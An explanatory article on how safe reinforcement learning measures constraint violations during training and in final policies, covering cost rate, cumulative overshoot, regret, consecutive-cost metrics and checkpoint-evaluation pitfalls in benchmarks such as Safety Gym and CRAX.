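# Training-time and deployment-time safety metrics in safe reinforcement learning

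## Constrained reinforcement learning and the two times at which safety is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be simulated or physical. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a robot includes its position, speed and surroundings. The agent chooses an action, the state changes, and the environment returns a reward, a number that is higher the better the agent is doing at its task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

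Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number to this loop, a cost that is above zero on any step where the agent does something unsafe. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost under a limit that the designer picks. Researchers measure safety at two times. They can count the violations the agent commits during training, or they can freeze the policy after training and measure its cost in test episodes. Both scores normally come from the training conditions, but anyone who wants to use the agent needs to know whether either score predicts how it will behave in a differently arranged room, on a slipperier floor, or when nobody supplies the cost any more.

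### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments for constrained reinforcement learning. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal task, the robot earns reward for moving towards a marked circle and more for entering it. Each time the robot enters the circle, the circle moves to a new random place. The floor also has circular hazards, which the robot can drive through without slowing down. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a hazard and 0 for every other step.

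Only the cost discourages the short cut, so an algorithm that ignores the cost will learn to take it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots the paths of a similar point robot in a newer and much faster benchmark. A policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses only reward, cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals in one episode. A policy trained with CRPO, which switches to cost-reducing updates whenever the estimated cost is over the limit, went round most of the hazards and still reached 31. These results illustrate the trade-off, but one episode per policy is too little data to measure it.

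Safety Gym also has two harder robots (Car, with two driven wheels, and Doggo, with four legs), two more tasks (pressing buttons and pushing a box), and other things to avoid, including fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". Each combination of robot and task has an unconstrained version for debugging and two constrained versions, the second denser than the first, for a total of 18 constrained environments.

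The Point robot has no map and receives only local observations. It senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, a ring of readings around the robot, with a separate ring for each kind of object. The online documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, lists 16 readings for the goal, each between 0 and 1, with a maximum distance of 3. The policy also cannot rely on memorising a layout, because the environment redraws the positions of the hazards, goal and robot at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues trained Point for 10 million steps in episodes of 1,000, so each run went through about 10,000 layouts. Whether new layouts from the same generator test generalisation is a separate question.

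After each action, the environment returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a separate dictionary called "info", which contains the cost. The learning algorithm uses the cost to change the network's parameters, but the policy itself normally takes only the observation as input. Point's policy therefore receives lidar readings of hazards but not the cost. If a trained policy steers around hazards, it does so because training has made certain lidar patterns produce a turn.

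### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a cost function, a cost limit $d$, and two ingredients that describe how the world runs: a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a transition rule $P$ that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$ of an episode of $T$ steps. The expected totals under a policy $\pi$ are

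$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The expectation is an average over episodes in which the start state is drawn from $\mu$, the actions follow $\pi$ and the transitions follow $P$. Some authors multiply the terms at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that later steps count for less. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted sums above. Tomilin and colleagues state the constraint with discounting but report undiscounted costs.

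Ray and colleagues set $d$ at 25, which allows Point to spend an average of 2.5% of each 1,000-step episode inside hazards. A policy that spends no steps in hazards in three out of four episodes and 100 steps in the fourth meets this limit exactly. In this literature, "safe" usually means only that a policy's expected total cost is within the limit. Some definitions are stricter, such as a limit on the probability of a high-cost episode or a separate constraint for every state, but Tomilin and colleagues describe the expected total as the most widely adopted formulation.

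A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1 the robot incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The right weight lay somewhere in between, but a designer could not work it out from the safety requirement. This is the practical reason to state a limit and let the algorithm set the weight.

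### Two ways of using the cost

A Lagrangian method treats the weight as a fine that adjusts itself. The policy update increases $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, where $\lambda$ is the fine per unit of cost, and the algorithm then updates the fine by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine goes up until the car meets it. Suppose Point averages 60 hazard steps per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The fine rises by 0.35 at that update, and it goes on rising until the average is down to 25. This is where the trouble starts. Because $\lambda$ accumulates past excesses, it keeps climbing for as long as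 cost is over the limit, however fast the cost is already falling, and it peaks at the very moment the cost gets back to 25. The policy overcorrects, the fine drains away, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a Doggo run in which cost and fine oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training. Their remedy adds terms that respond to the current size of the excess and to how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings.

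Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, carries no fine over from one update to the next. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict the effect of small changes, and then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

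Here the advantages $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the extra reward and extra cost expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$. The states are collected by running $\pi_k$, and the actions come from the candidate $\pi$. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the candidate's choices differ from the current policy's, and the candidates within distance $\delta$ form the "trust region", where the predictions should be reliable. If an earlier error has put the policy so far over the limit that no candidate in the region satisfies the constraint, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this problem can exceed the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. This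 bound is loose, since with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The discounted total of a 0-or-1 cost cannot exceed 100, so for such a cost the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07.

Experiments disagree about which approach is safer, partly because they measured safety at different times. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held cost close to the limit through most of training. In the circle task, their Lagrangian baseline kept the four-legged robot's cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty could adjust. They acknowledged that the baseline usually ended with a policy that met the constraint.

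Ray and colleagues measured safety at the end of training in Safety Gym and found the reverse. On a scale where unconstrained PPO's excess over the limit is 1, CPO's final excess averaged 0.593, against 0.026 and 0.018 for two Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO and harder environments. They had also left out a component of the original CPO, a learned predictor of upcoming failures that tightens the constraint, so the two results are not fully comparable. Lagrangian methods have since become the default, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as dominating model-free safe reinforcement learning. These methods still oscillate, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce the oscillation.

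### Violations while learning and violations afterwards

Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. A designer can require the final policy to meet the limit, $J_C(\pi_K)\le d$, or require every policy to meet it, $J_C(\pi_k)\le d$ for all $k$. Stooke and colleagues state both versions and say that safe reinforcement learning should aim for the stricter one. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each period.

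Violations during learning harm whatever the agent interacts with while it learns, and the final policy's violations harm whatever it interacts with afterwards. Which of the two scores counts real damage therefore depends on where the agent is trained.

Safety violations during training in simulation cause no physical harm. Tomilin and colleagues ran every algorithm for 500 million steps, simulated on a graphics processor. At their point robot's control interval of 0.008 seconds, this amounts to about 46 days of continuous driving. If an engineer then copied the frozen policy to a physical robot, only that policy's violations would affect real objects, and the training record would matter only as far as it helped predict them.

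Achiam and colleagues describe an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory, where it could damage itself or the plant, or injure people nearby. The example is hypothetical, but the argument doesn't depend on data from a real training run. OpenAI points out that the arm might flail at random at the start of training because it hasn't learned anything yet. Even if the final policy is faultless, people may already have been injured during training. Barriers or an automatic shutdown can protect people from an arm bolted to the floor, but OpenAI doubts that such measures will always be possible for systems that operate in a wider range of conditions.

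The learning algorithm alone cannot be relied on to remove these early violations. As Ray and colleagues observe, standard methods that neither model the environment nor store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. An agent that starts with random behaviour and learns about hazards only through the cost signal has to enter some of them. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, training-time and deployment-time safety are even harder to separate, because its violations during training are also violations in use.

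Ray and colleagues expected more training to happen in the real world because simulators would struggle to reproduce human behaviour. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the forecast four years later in *Safety-Gymnasium*. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues described a different trend, in which simulators are fast enough for very large training runs and some of the resulting policies are transferred to physical robots. The benchmark violations discussed here all happened in software, so a low training-time score in Safety Gym prevents no immediate harm, though achieving one is practice for learning on real machines.

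### Three changes between training and use

The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ depends on $\mu$ and $P$ as well as on the policy. If $\mu$ or $P$ changes, the expected cost of a fixed policy can cross the limit. A difference in $\mu$ or $P$ between training and deployment is called a shift.

Unseen layouts are a shift in $\mu$. The robot, its motors and the definition of a hazard stay the same, but the hazards, goals and starting position are arranged in ways the agent did not encounter in training. Almost every Safety Gym episode has an unseen layout in a weak sense, because the environment samples a new layout each time. In a stronger sense, unseen layouts come from a different generator, which might place twice as many hazards or line them up into a corridor.

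When the dynamics change, $P$ shifts, so the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome. The robot may be heavier, its motors weaker or the floor more slippery. Point might start its turn at a distance from a hazard that was safe in training and still slide into it, even though its lidar detected the hazard correctly.

Removing the cost signal changes neither $\mu$ nor $P$. The hazards are where they were and do the same harm, but the environment no longer returns a cost to the agent or its learning algorithm. (An experimenter can still count hazard entries separately to score the test.) This makes no difference to a frozen policy that takes only observations as input, because the same lidar readings produce the same actions. It can make a difference if the agent is still learning, since the algorithm then has a reward to increase and no cost to limit. It can also matter for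 the minority of methods that give the policy cost information. Sauté, one of the algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues tested, adds a safety budget to the observation, and without the cost signal, the policy no longer receives the correct remaining budget.

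## Measuring violations during training

Ray and colleagues recommend three scores for a training run: the final policy's average reward per episode, whether its average cost is within the limit, and the average cost per step over all of training. Only the last is a training-time metric, and other researchers have used different ones, both before and since. Some count every unsafe step, some count only the cost above the limit, and one detects long unbroken stretches of unsafe steps. The metrics also differ in whether they cover the agent's behavior while learning or its policies' behavior in separate tests.

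### Counting every unsafe step

The simplest score is a count of violations. Over $n$ steps of training it is

$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_t>0],$$

where the bracket is 1 if step $t$ has a cost and 0 if it does not. According to Ray and colleagues, three earlier groups counted how often an agent entered an undesired state during training. Others compared learning curves by eye and preferred the methods whose cost had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

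"Violations" may mean different things in different papers, because a count can be of unsafe steps, entries into hazards, or episodes over the cost limit. If Point drives into a hazard and stays there for 40 steps, that is one entry, 40 unsafe steps, and one episode over the limit of 25. If it clips the edges of 40 hazards for one step each, there are still 40 unsafe steps, but 40 entries. A count also ignores severity. This doesn't matter in Safety Gym, where the default cost is 0 or 1 and $N$ equals the total cost. In CRAX, though, the cost of some hazards increases with how far the robot has gone in, so a graze and a drive through the centre add equally to the count but not to the total cost.

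Longer runs usually have higher counts, simply because they contain more steps. The cost rate removes this effect by dividing the total cost by the number of steps:

$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}c_t .$$

With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run whose average cost equals the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Over Point's 10 million training steps, that is 250,000 steps inside hazards.

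Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defend it on several grounds. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened per step. The rate allows comparison between runs of different lengths, although a bad start has little effect on the average of a much longer run. It includes the cost of episodes that stayed within the limit, because equal costs usually carry equal risk wherever they occur. It is also easy to compare with the limit $d$. If $T_{ep}$ is the average episode length, training episodes stayed within the limit on average exactly when $\rho_c T_{ep}\le d$.

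Cost rate does not show how often a run exceeds its cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A run with a cost of 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025, and so does a run that alternates between 0 and 50, even though the second run exceeds the limit in half its episodes. This flaw affects Lagrangian methods, the most common family of algorithms, because their costs tend to oscillate in this way.

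### Counting only the cost above the limit

Tomilin and colleagues use a score that separates these two runs. Let $\hat C(t)$ be the episodic cost measured when the policy is evaluated after $t$ training steps, and let training run from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Their cumulative overshoot, which they call cumulative violation or CumViol, is

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

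The integral adds up the cost above the limit and counts any time below the limit as zero. Dividing by the length of training turns the sum into an average, so the name "cumulative" is slightly misleading. Dividing by $d$ then expresses that average as a fraction of the limit. A score of 0.5 means that the average excess over training was half the limit. The steady run at 25 scores 0, and the run that alternates between 0 and 50 scores 0.5.

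However, overshoot gives the same score of 0 to a run that stays at 24 hazard steps per episode and a run that never enters a hazard. With 1,000-step episodes and 10 million training steps, the first run spends 240,000 steps inside hazards. If the designer regards 25 hazard steps per episode as harmless, overshoot is the right score, but if every hazard step does some damage and 25 is only the most the designer will tolerate, cost rate describes the damage better.

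An algorithm can also try to minimise overshoot. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes Simmer, which begins training with a stricter limit than the designer wants and gradually relaxes it. The schedule's objective is to minimise the amount by which cost exceeds the designer's real limit, summed over all rounds of training. Overshooting the temporary limit adds nothing to this sum if the cost stays within the real limit, so the early rounds have some room for error. Sootla and colleagues considered this objective too hard to optimise directly and adjusted the limit with two simpler rules.

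This invented example, with a cost limit of 25, shows how far training-time scores can differ from the final policy's cost. Each method's episodic cost is measured at five equally spaced points in training, and each point represents a fifth of the run. Method A's costs are 80, 50, 30, 20 and 15. Method B's cost is 24 at the first four points and 35 at the last.

| Score | Method A | Method B | Lower |
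|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | 39 | 26.2 | B |
| Cumulative overshoot | 0.68 | 0.08 | B |
| Final cost | 15 | 35 | A |

A's mean is 195 / 5 = 39, which gives a cost rate of 0.039 with 1,000-step episodes, compared with 0.0262 for B. A exceeds the limit of 25 by 55, 25 and 5 at its first three points. The total excess is 85, or 17 per point on average, so A's overshoot is 17 / 25 = 0.68. B exceeds the limit only once, by 10, so its average excess is 2 and its overshoot is 0.08. B scores much better on both training-time metrics, but its final policy is 10 over the limit, while A's is 10 under it.

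Ray and colleagues would rank A first. They rank any agent that ends training within the limit above any agent that ends over it, and use cost rate only to compare agents that end within the limit. They say that other rules will suit other situations. Someone training a physical robot among people might well reject A for its violations during training and B for ending over the limit.

### Weak and strong regret

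Theoretical work on constrained reinforcement learning asks how fast violations pile up as an agent learns. It measures this by regret, the accumulated shortfall from a standard, which in this case is the cost limit. If the agent runs policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, for $K$ episodes in total, the two versions of constraint regret are

$$R_{\text{weak}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad R_{\text{strong}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

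*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) writes the constraint as a reward that must stay above a threshold, so its formulas have the opposite signs but the same meaning. In weak regret, an episode below the limit contributes a negative term, which cancels part of the excess from another episode. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls these "error cancellations". Strong regret prevents them by replacing every negative term with zero.

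The run that alternates between 0 and 50 has a weak regret of zero after every pair of episodes, while its strong regret rises by 25 with each pair. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next, which does not undo the crash. If we treat the five points in the table as five episodes, A has a weak regret of 70 and a strong regret of 85. The difference of 15 comes from its last two points, which are 5 and 10 below the limit. B has a weak regret of 6 and a strong regret of 10.

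When all episodes have the same length, weak regret divided by $K$ is the mean episodic cost minus the limit, so cost rate contains the same information. Strong regret divided by $Kd$ is cumulative overshoot (here, 85/125 = 0.68). Cost rate, unlike overshoot, therefore lets episodes below the limit offset violations in others. These equalities ignore sampling error, since regret uses expected costs and an experimenter has only estimates of them.

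Each term in the strong sum is at least as large as the matching term in the weak sum, so an upper bound on strong regret is also an upper bound on weak regret. The reverse does not hold, as *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) notes. Strong regret also limits the number of episodes whose expected cost is at least $\epsilon$ over the limit. Each one adds at least $\epsilon$ to the sum, so there can be at most $R_{\text{strong}}(K)/\epsilon$ of them. If the limit is 25 and strong regret is 5,000 after 10,000 episodes, at most 1,000 episodes can have had an expected cost of 30 or more. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that, for its algorithm, this number grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}/\epsilon$, so such episodes become a smaller and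 smaller share of the total.

Guarantees on strong regret are harder to prove, and for years the proofs for standard Lagrangian-type algorithms covered only weak regret. Müller and colleagues trace this to the algorithms themselves, whose policies oscillate around a good solution and are safe only on average. Their algorithm shrinks the penalty slightly at every update, so that the effect of past violations fades, and rewards the policy for varying its actions. They prove that strong regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, so it does not apply to a robot with continuous lidar readings.

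Weak regret bounds the expected cost of a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random and runs it for an episode. If weak regret is zero, the mixture's expected cost equals the limit. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, object that people deploy a single policy rather than an average of all the policies from training.

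Strong regret still lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones under the same policy, because it uses each policy's expected cost, as the constraint does. A designer who finds those high-cost episodes unacceptable has to change both the constraint and the metric.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

All of these scores add up costs regardless of how they are spaced within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that earns reward for approaching the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a forbidden zone. They show two paths with similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 on one and 3 on the other. They regard the longer run as more harmful, and also as less useful for learning, because the agent learns little about where the boundary is once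 it is deep inside the zone.

Their score is the Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps, or EMCC. For a trajectory $\tau$ of length $l_\tau$, let $m_\tau$ be the length of its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. A rollout $D$ is the batch of trajectories that the agent collects before it updates its policy. Then

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{MCC}_D\big].$$

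The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues divide it into thirds, so that good behaviour late in training cannot hide a dangerous beginning.
2. In each trajectory from that part, find the longest unsafe run and divide it by the trajectory's length.
3. Keep the largest of these fractions in each rollout.
4. Discard all but the highest values across rollouts. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, the top 10% remained.
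5. Average what is left.

Suppose the Point robot spends 40 steps of a 1,000-step episode inside hazards. The episode's cost is 40 whether or not those steps are consecutive, but the longest run of them, as a fraction of episode length, is 0.04 if they are all consecutive and 0.001 if no two are. Whether consecutive steps are worse depends on the hazard. One long run is worse for a motor that overheats, but a vase may break at the first touch, in which case the number of entries matters more than their duration.

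EMCC is hard to compare between algorithms that collect different numbers of trajectories per rollout. In these experiments, the algorithms that reuse stored experience collected one trajectory per rollout and the others collected at least ten. Taking the maximum of ten trajectories raises the score even if the agents behave identically. If 1% of trajectories contain a long unsafe run, independently of one another, then about 10% of ten-trajectory rollouts contain at least one, so nearly all of the top 10% of rollouts would have a long run. With one trajectory per rollout, only about a tenth of the top 10% would. A low EMCC also doesn't guarantee a small total cost, and one algorithm achieved low values by taking the shortest route straight through the forbidden zone.

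### Whose behaviour counts

Ray and colleagues want regret to reflect all of the agent's experience, not just its behaviour in separate tests, so their cost rate covers every training step, including exploratory mistakes. Tomilin and colleagues calculate overshoot from evaluations of the policy at points during training. If training happens on a physical machine, cost rate measures harm that has occurred, while overshoot estimates the harm that the successive policies would have caused under test conditions.

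Costs in training and evaluation can differ considerably. A learning agent chooses some actions at random to explore, and an evaluation may reduce or remove this randomness. A policy that steers close to hazards might have a cost of 40 per episode in training, when random actions take it into them, and 10 in tests without random actions. Its overshoot in the tests would be 0 even if it exceeded the limit in every training episode. Some training actions don't come from a policy. In the Safety-Gymnasium runs of Eckel and colleagues, the algorithms that reuse stored experience began with 50,000 purely random steps, equivalent to 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. No evaluation of a policy would include the cost of these steps. Evaluations can also miss what happens between them. In the example above, A's cost could have risen to 200 between its first two points without changing any number in the table.

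The cost rate during training doesn't estimate how any single policy would behave without exploration, because it averages over every policy used, with exploration included. Ray and colleagues, for example, updated the Point robot's policy after every 30,000 steps, so a run of 10 million steps went through about 333 policies. Separate evaluations are better suited to estimating how one policy behaves. On a physical robot, though, the test episodes can also cause harm, and a full account of training would have to include their costs.

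### Short episodes, discarded runs and blocked actions

Every episode in Ray and colleagues' experiments lasted 1,000 steps, so an episodic cost of 25 always meant a cost rate of 0.025 per step. Many environments end an episode when the robot falls over, as CRAX does for its ant, humanoid, spider, walker and hopper robots. If a robot spends 20 steps in an unsafe state and falls after 50 steps, its episodic cost is 20. This is under a limit of 25, so the overshoot is 0, but the cost rate is 0.4 per step, which is 16 times 0.025. In one hopper comparison, Eckel and colleagues found that the algorithm with the lower episodic cost early in training also had much shorter episodes and a higher EMCC.

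Dividing by episode length, as cost rate and EMCC do, corrects for this, but sometimes by too much. In the EMCC calculation, a 5-step episode in which every step is unsafe gets the maximum fraction of 1, while a run of 300 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode gets 0.3. Another remedy is to assign a cost to the fall itself, as Tomilin and colleagues do in their Pathway task, where a robot has to walk without stepping on hazards.

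Published scores usually leave out tuning runs. Researchers try several values for hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update) and publish results for the values they chose. Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and gave no costs for the tuning runs. Tomilin and colleagues swept over many settings and calculated overshoot from the same runs that supplied their final results. On a physical robot, the violations in the discarded runs would be real too. If an engineer tries 20 settings for 10 million steps each, all at a cost rate of 0.025, the robot spends 5 million steps in hazards, and the published run accounts for only 250,000 of them. Including the other 19 runs would leave the cost rate at 0.025, because cost and steps increase in proportion. Only a total shows the extra harm, and the true total would probably be higher than in this example, since researchers often discard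 settings because of bad results.

When a safety filter replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out, the environment records no cost, and the step counts as safe in every score in this section. This is correct as a record of harm, because nothing unsafe happened. But a policy that proposes 300 unsafe actions per episode and has them all blocked gets the same cost rate as a policy that proposes none, and the difference will matter if the policy ever runs without the filter. A separate count of blocked actions would reveal this difference.

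Counts of violations during training need care too, as *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) illustrates. The agent learns a barrier function $B$ alongside its policy. The function is at most $\eta$ at the start state, at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most $(\eta+cT)/\nu$. When the algorithm detects a violation, it fits a simple local model of the dynamics and substitutes the closest action that keeps the predicted $B$ at or below $\nu$.

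Majumdar and colleagues report between 24 and 105,113 violations during training, depending on the environment. They explain that a barrier with a narrower safe region produces more violations, so the count partly reflects how strict the barrier is, as well as how dangerously the agent behaved. They give no counts for the algorithms they compare against because, they say, those algorithms don't set a probability of violation. But researchers can count visits to unsafe states under any algorithm, and without those counts readers can't tell whether the filter made training safer.

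They also report how far into training 90% of the violations had occurred, and conclude that violations fall significantly in the later stages. The fall is clear for an inverted pendulum, where 90% of the violations had occurred after 7% of training. For a car on a hill, that point came only after 82% of training, close to the 90% expected if violations were spread evenly.

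## Measuring the safety of the final policy

A final-policy metric estimates the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ of the policy that training leaves behind. The experimenter chooses a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy's parameters), freezes it, decides how it will select actions, runs $n$ test episodes with total costs $C_1,\dots,C_n$, and averages them:

$$\hat J_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i .$$

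The policy passes if this average is within the limit.

Small choices in measurement can change whether a policy is judged safe, because constrained algorithms often finish very close to the cost limit. On the easiest version of CRAX's Goal task, Tomilin and colleagues recorded average costs between 24.8 and 25.2 for five constrained algorithms. The limit was 25, so three passed and two failed. One of the two that failed was FOCOPS, a trust-region method, which earned the highest reward in the test.

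### Choosing and freezing a checkpoint

The simplest rule is to test the last checkpoint, as Tomilin and colleagues did after 500 million steps. But if the algorithm's cost oscillates, the result depends partly on when training happens to stop. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, was both far above and far below the cost limit more often than CPO was. A run whose cost swings between 15 and 35 might pass if training stops in a trough and fail if it stops slightly later. The policy from the trough is safer, since freezing it stops the swings, but its score doesn't reliably predict the result of another run of the same algorithm.

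Testing many checkpoints and keeping the safest-looking one is a bigger problem. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and 20 checkpoints all have an expected cost of 30, with a standard deviation of 20 across episodes. If each checkpoint is tested for 10 episodes, its average cost has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{10}\approx 6.3$. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, each checkpoint has about a 21% chance of averaging below 25, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is $1-0.79^{20}$, or about 99%. An experimenter who reports the lowest average will therefore almost always report a policy that seems to meet the limit, although none of them does. Running fresh episodes on the chosen checkpoint corrects this, since their average would be near 30.

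In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) selected checkpoints by how closely a simulated humanoid's walk resembled a human's. They tested the policies every 200,000 steps over 100 million steps, with 10 episodes per seed, and reported the score from the step with the best average over three seeds. For their most complex humanoid, which has 90 muscles, this was at 21 million steps, and the score declined afterwards. They describe these results as the best observed, and using one step for all three seeds makes a lucky pick less likely. But they used the same episodes to select the checkpoint and to score it. Applied to cost, this procedure would make policies look safer than they are.

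CRAX policies rescale their observations using a running mean and standard deviation, which must be frozen along with the network's weights. If these statistics keep updating during the test, the same lidar reading produces a different input to the network, and the policy changes from one episode to the next. It is also not entirely clear that the published CRAX costs come from frozen policies. Tomilin and colleagues write in their main text that they averaged 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but in an appendix that the reported costs come from training rollouts, which would include exploration.

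### Sampled or mean actions

For each control, the policy network in CRAX outputs the centre and width of a bell curve. During training, the agent draws its action at random from this curve. In a test, the agent can either keep drawing at random or always take the action at the centre. Milosevic and colleagues used the second option for their walking humanoids. Tomilin and colleagues do not say which they used.

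Taking the mean action often lowers the cost of a policy that steers close to hazards, but it can raise the cost. If the policy's mean action inside a hazard is close to zero, the robot stays where it is and incurs a cost on every step, while actions sampled from the policy might eventually move it out.

Sampling actions from the policy and always taking its mean action are two different policies. The constraint $J_C(\pi)\le d$ applies to actions sampled from $\pi$, so an algorithm that holds $J_C$ at exactly 25 for the sampled policy does not guarantee that the mean policy satisfies the constraint. A test should choose actions the same way the robot will after deployment.

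### Averaging the cost and comparing it with the limit

An average over a limited number of episodes has a sampling error. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 128 episodes has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{128}\approx 2.7$. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 would then usually score between 20 and 30, and would pass about half the time. To show with reasonable confidence that a policy meets the limit, its average would have to be below about 20. (A lower cost may also leave some room for changed dynamics, but tests under the training conditions can't establish that.)

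Researchers rarely require this margin when they report that a policy meets its cost limit. After 3 million steps on a Safety-Gymnasium version of the Goal task, one algorithm from Milosevic and colleagues had an average cost of 23.3, with a confidence interval extending up to 11.4 from the average. They counted the algorithm as meeting the limit of 25.

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on conventions for comparing its cost with the limit. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe only if its cost is below 25, although the formal constraint allows exactly 25. On the hardest version of a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, CRPO earned a reward of 140.0 at a cost that rounds to 25.0. Tomilin and colleagues counted this as unsafe, which left FOCOPS as the best safe algorithm with a reward of 125.4. They also used the same limit for tasks of different lengths, which allows an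 average cost of 0.125 per step in the 200-step reaching task but only 0.0125 in the 2,000-step pushing task.

Some cost limits are so loose that meeting them is weak evidence of safety. In the easiest version of the Pathway walking task, unconstrained PPO, which ignores the cost during training, met the limit with an average cost of 15.0. FOCOPS had a cost of only 6.2, but it earned about a tenth of PPO's reward, so it met the limit mainly because it had barely learned the task.

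The type of average matters too. Milosevic and colleagues summarise cost across environments and seeds with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme runs from distorting a comparison of rewards, but the highest quarter of costs contains the most dangerous results. Four policies with costs of 5, 10, 15 and 200 have a mean of 57.5 and an interquartile mean of 12.5, so with a limit of 25, the group fails on the mean but passes on the interquartile mean.

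### Rare, severe episodes

Even the ordinary mean can hide a few very bad episodes. Suppose policy A has a cost of 20 in each of 100 test episodes, while policy B has a cost of 5 in 95 of them and 305 in the other five. Both have a mean of 20 and pass, but in those five episodes policy B spends almost a third of its 1,000 steps inside hazards.

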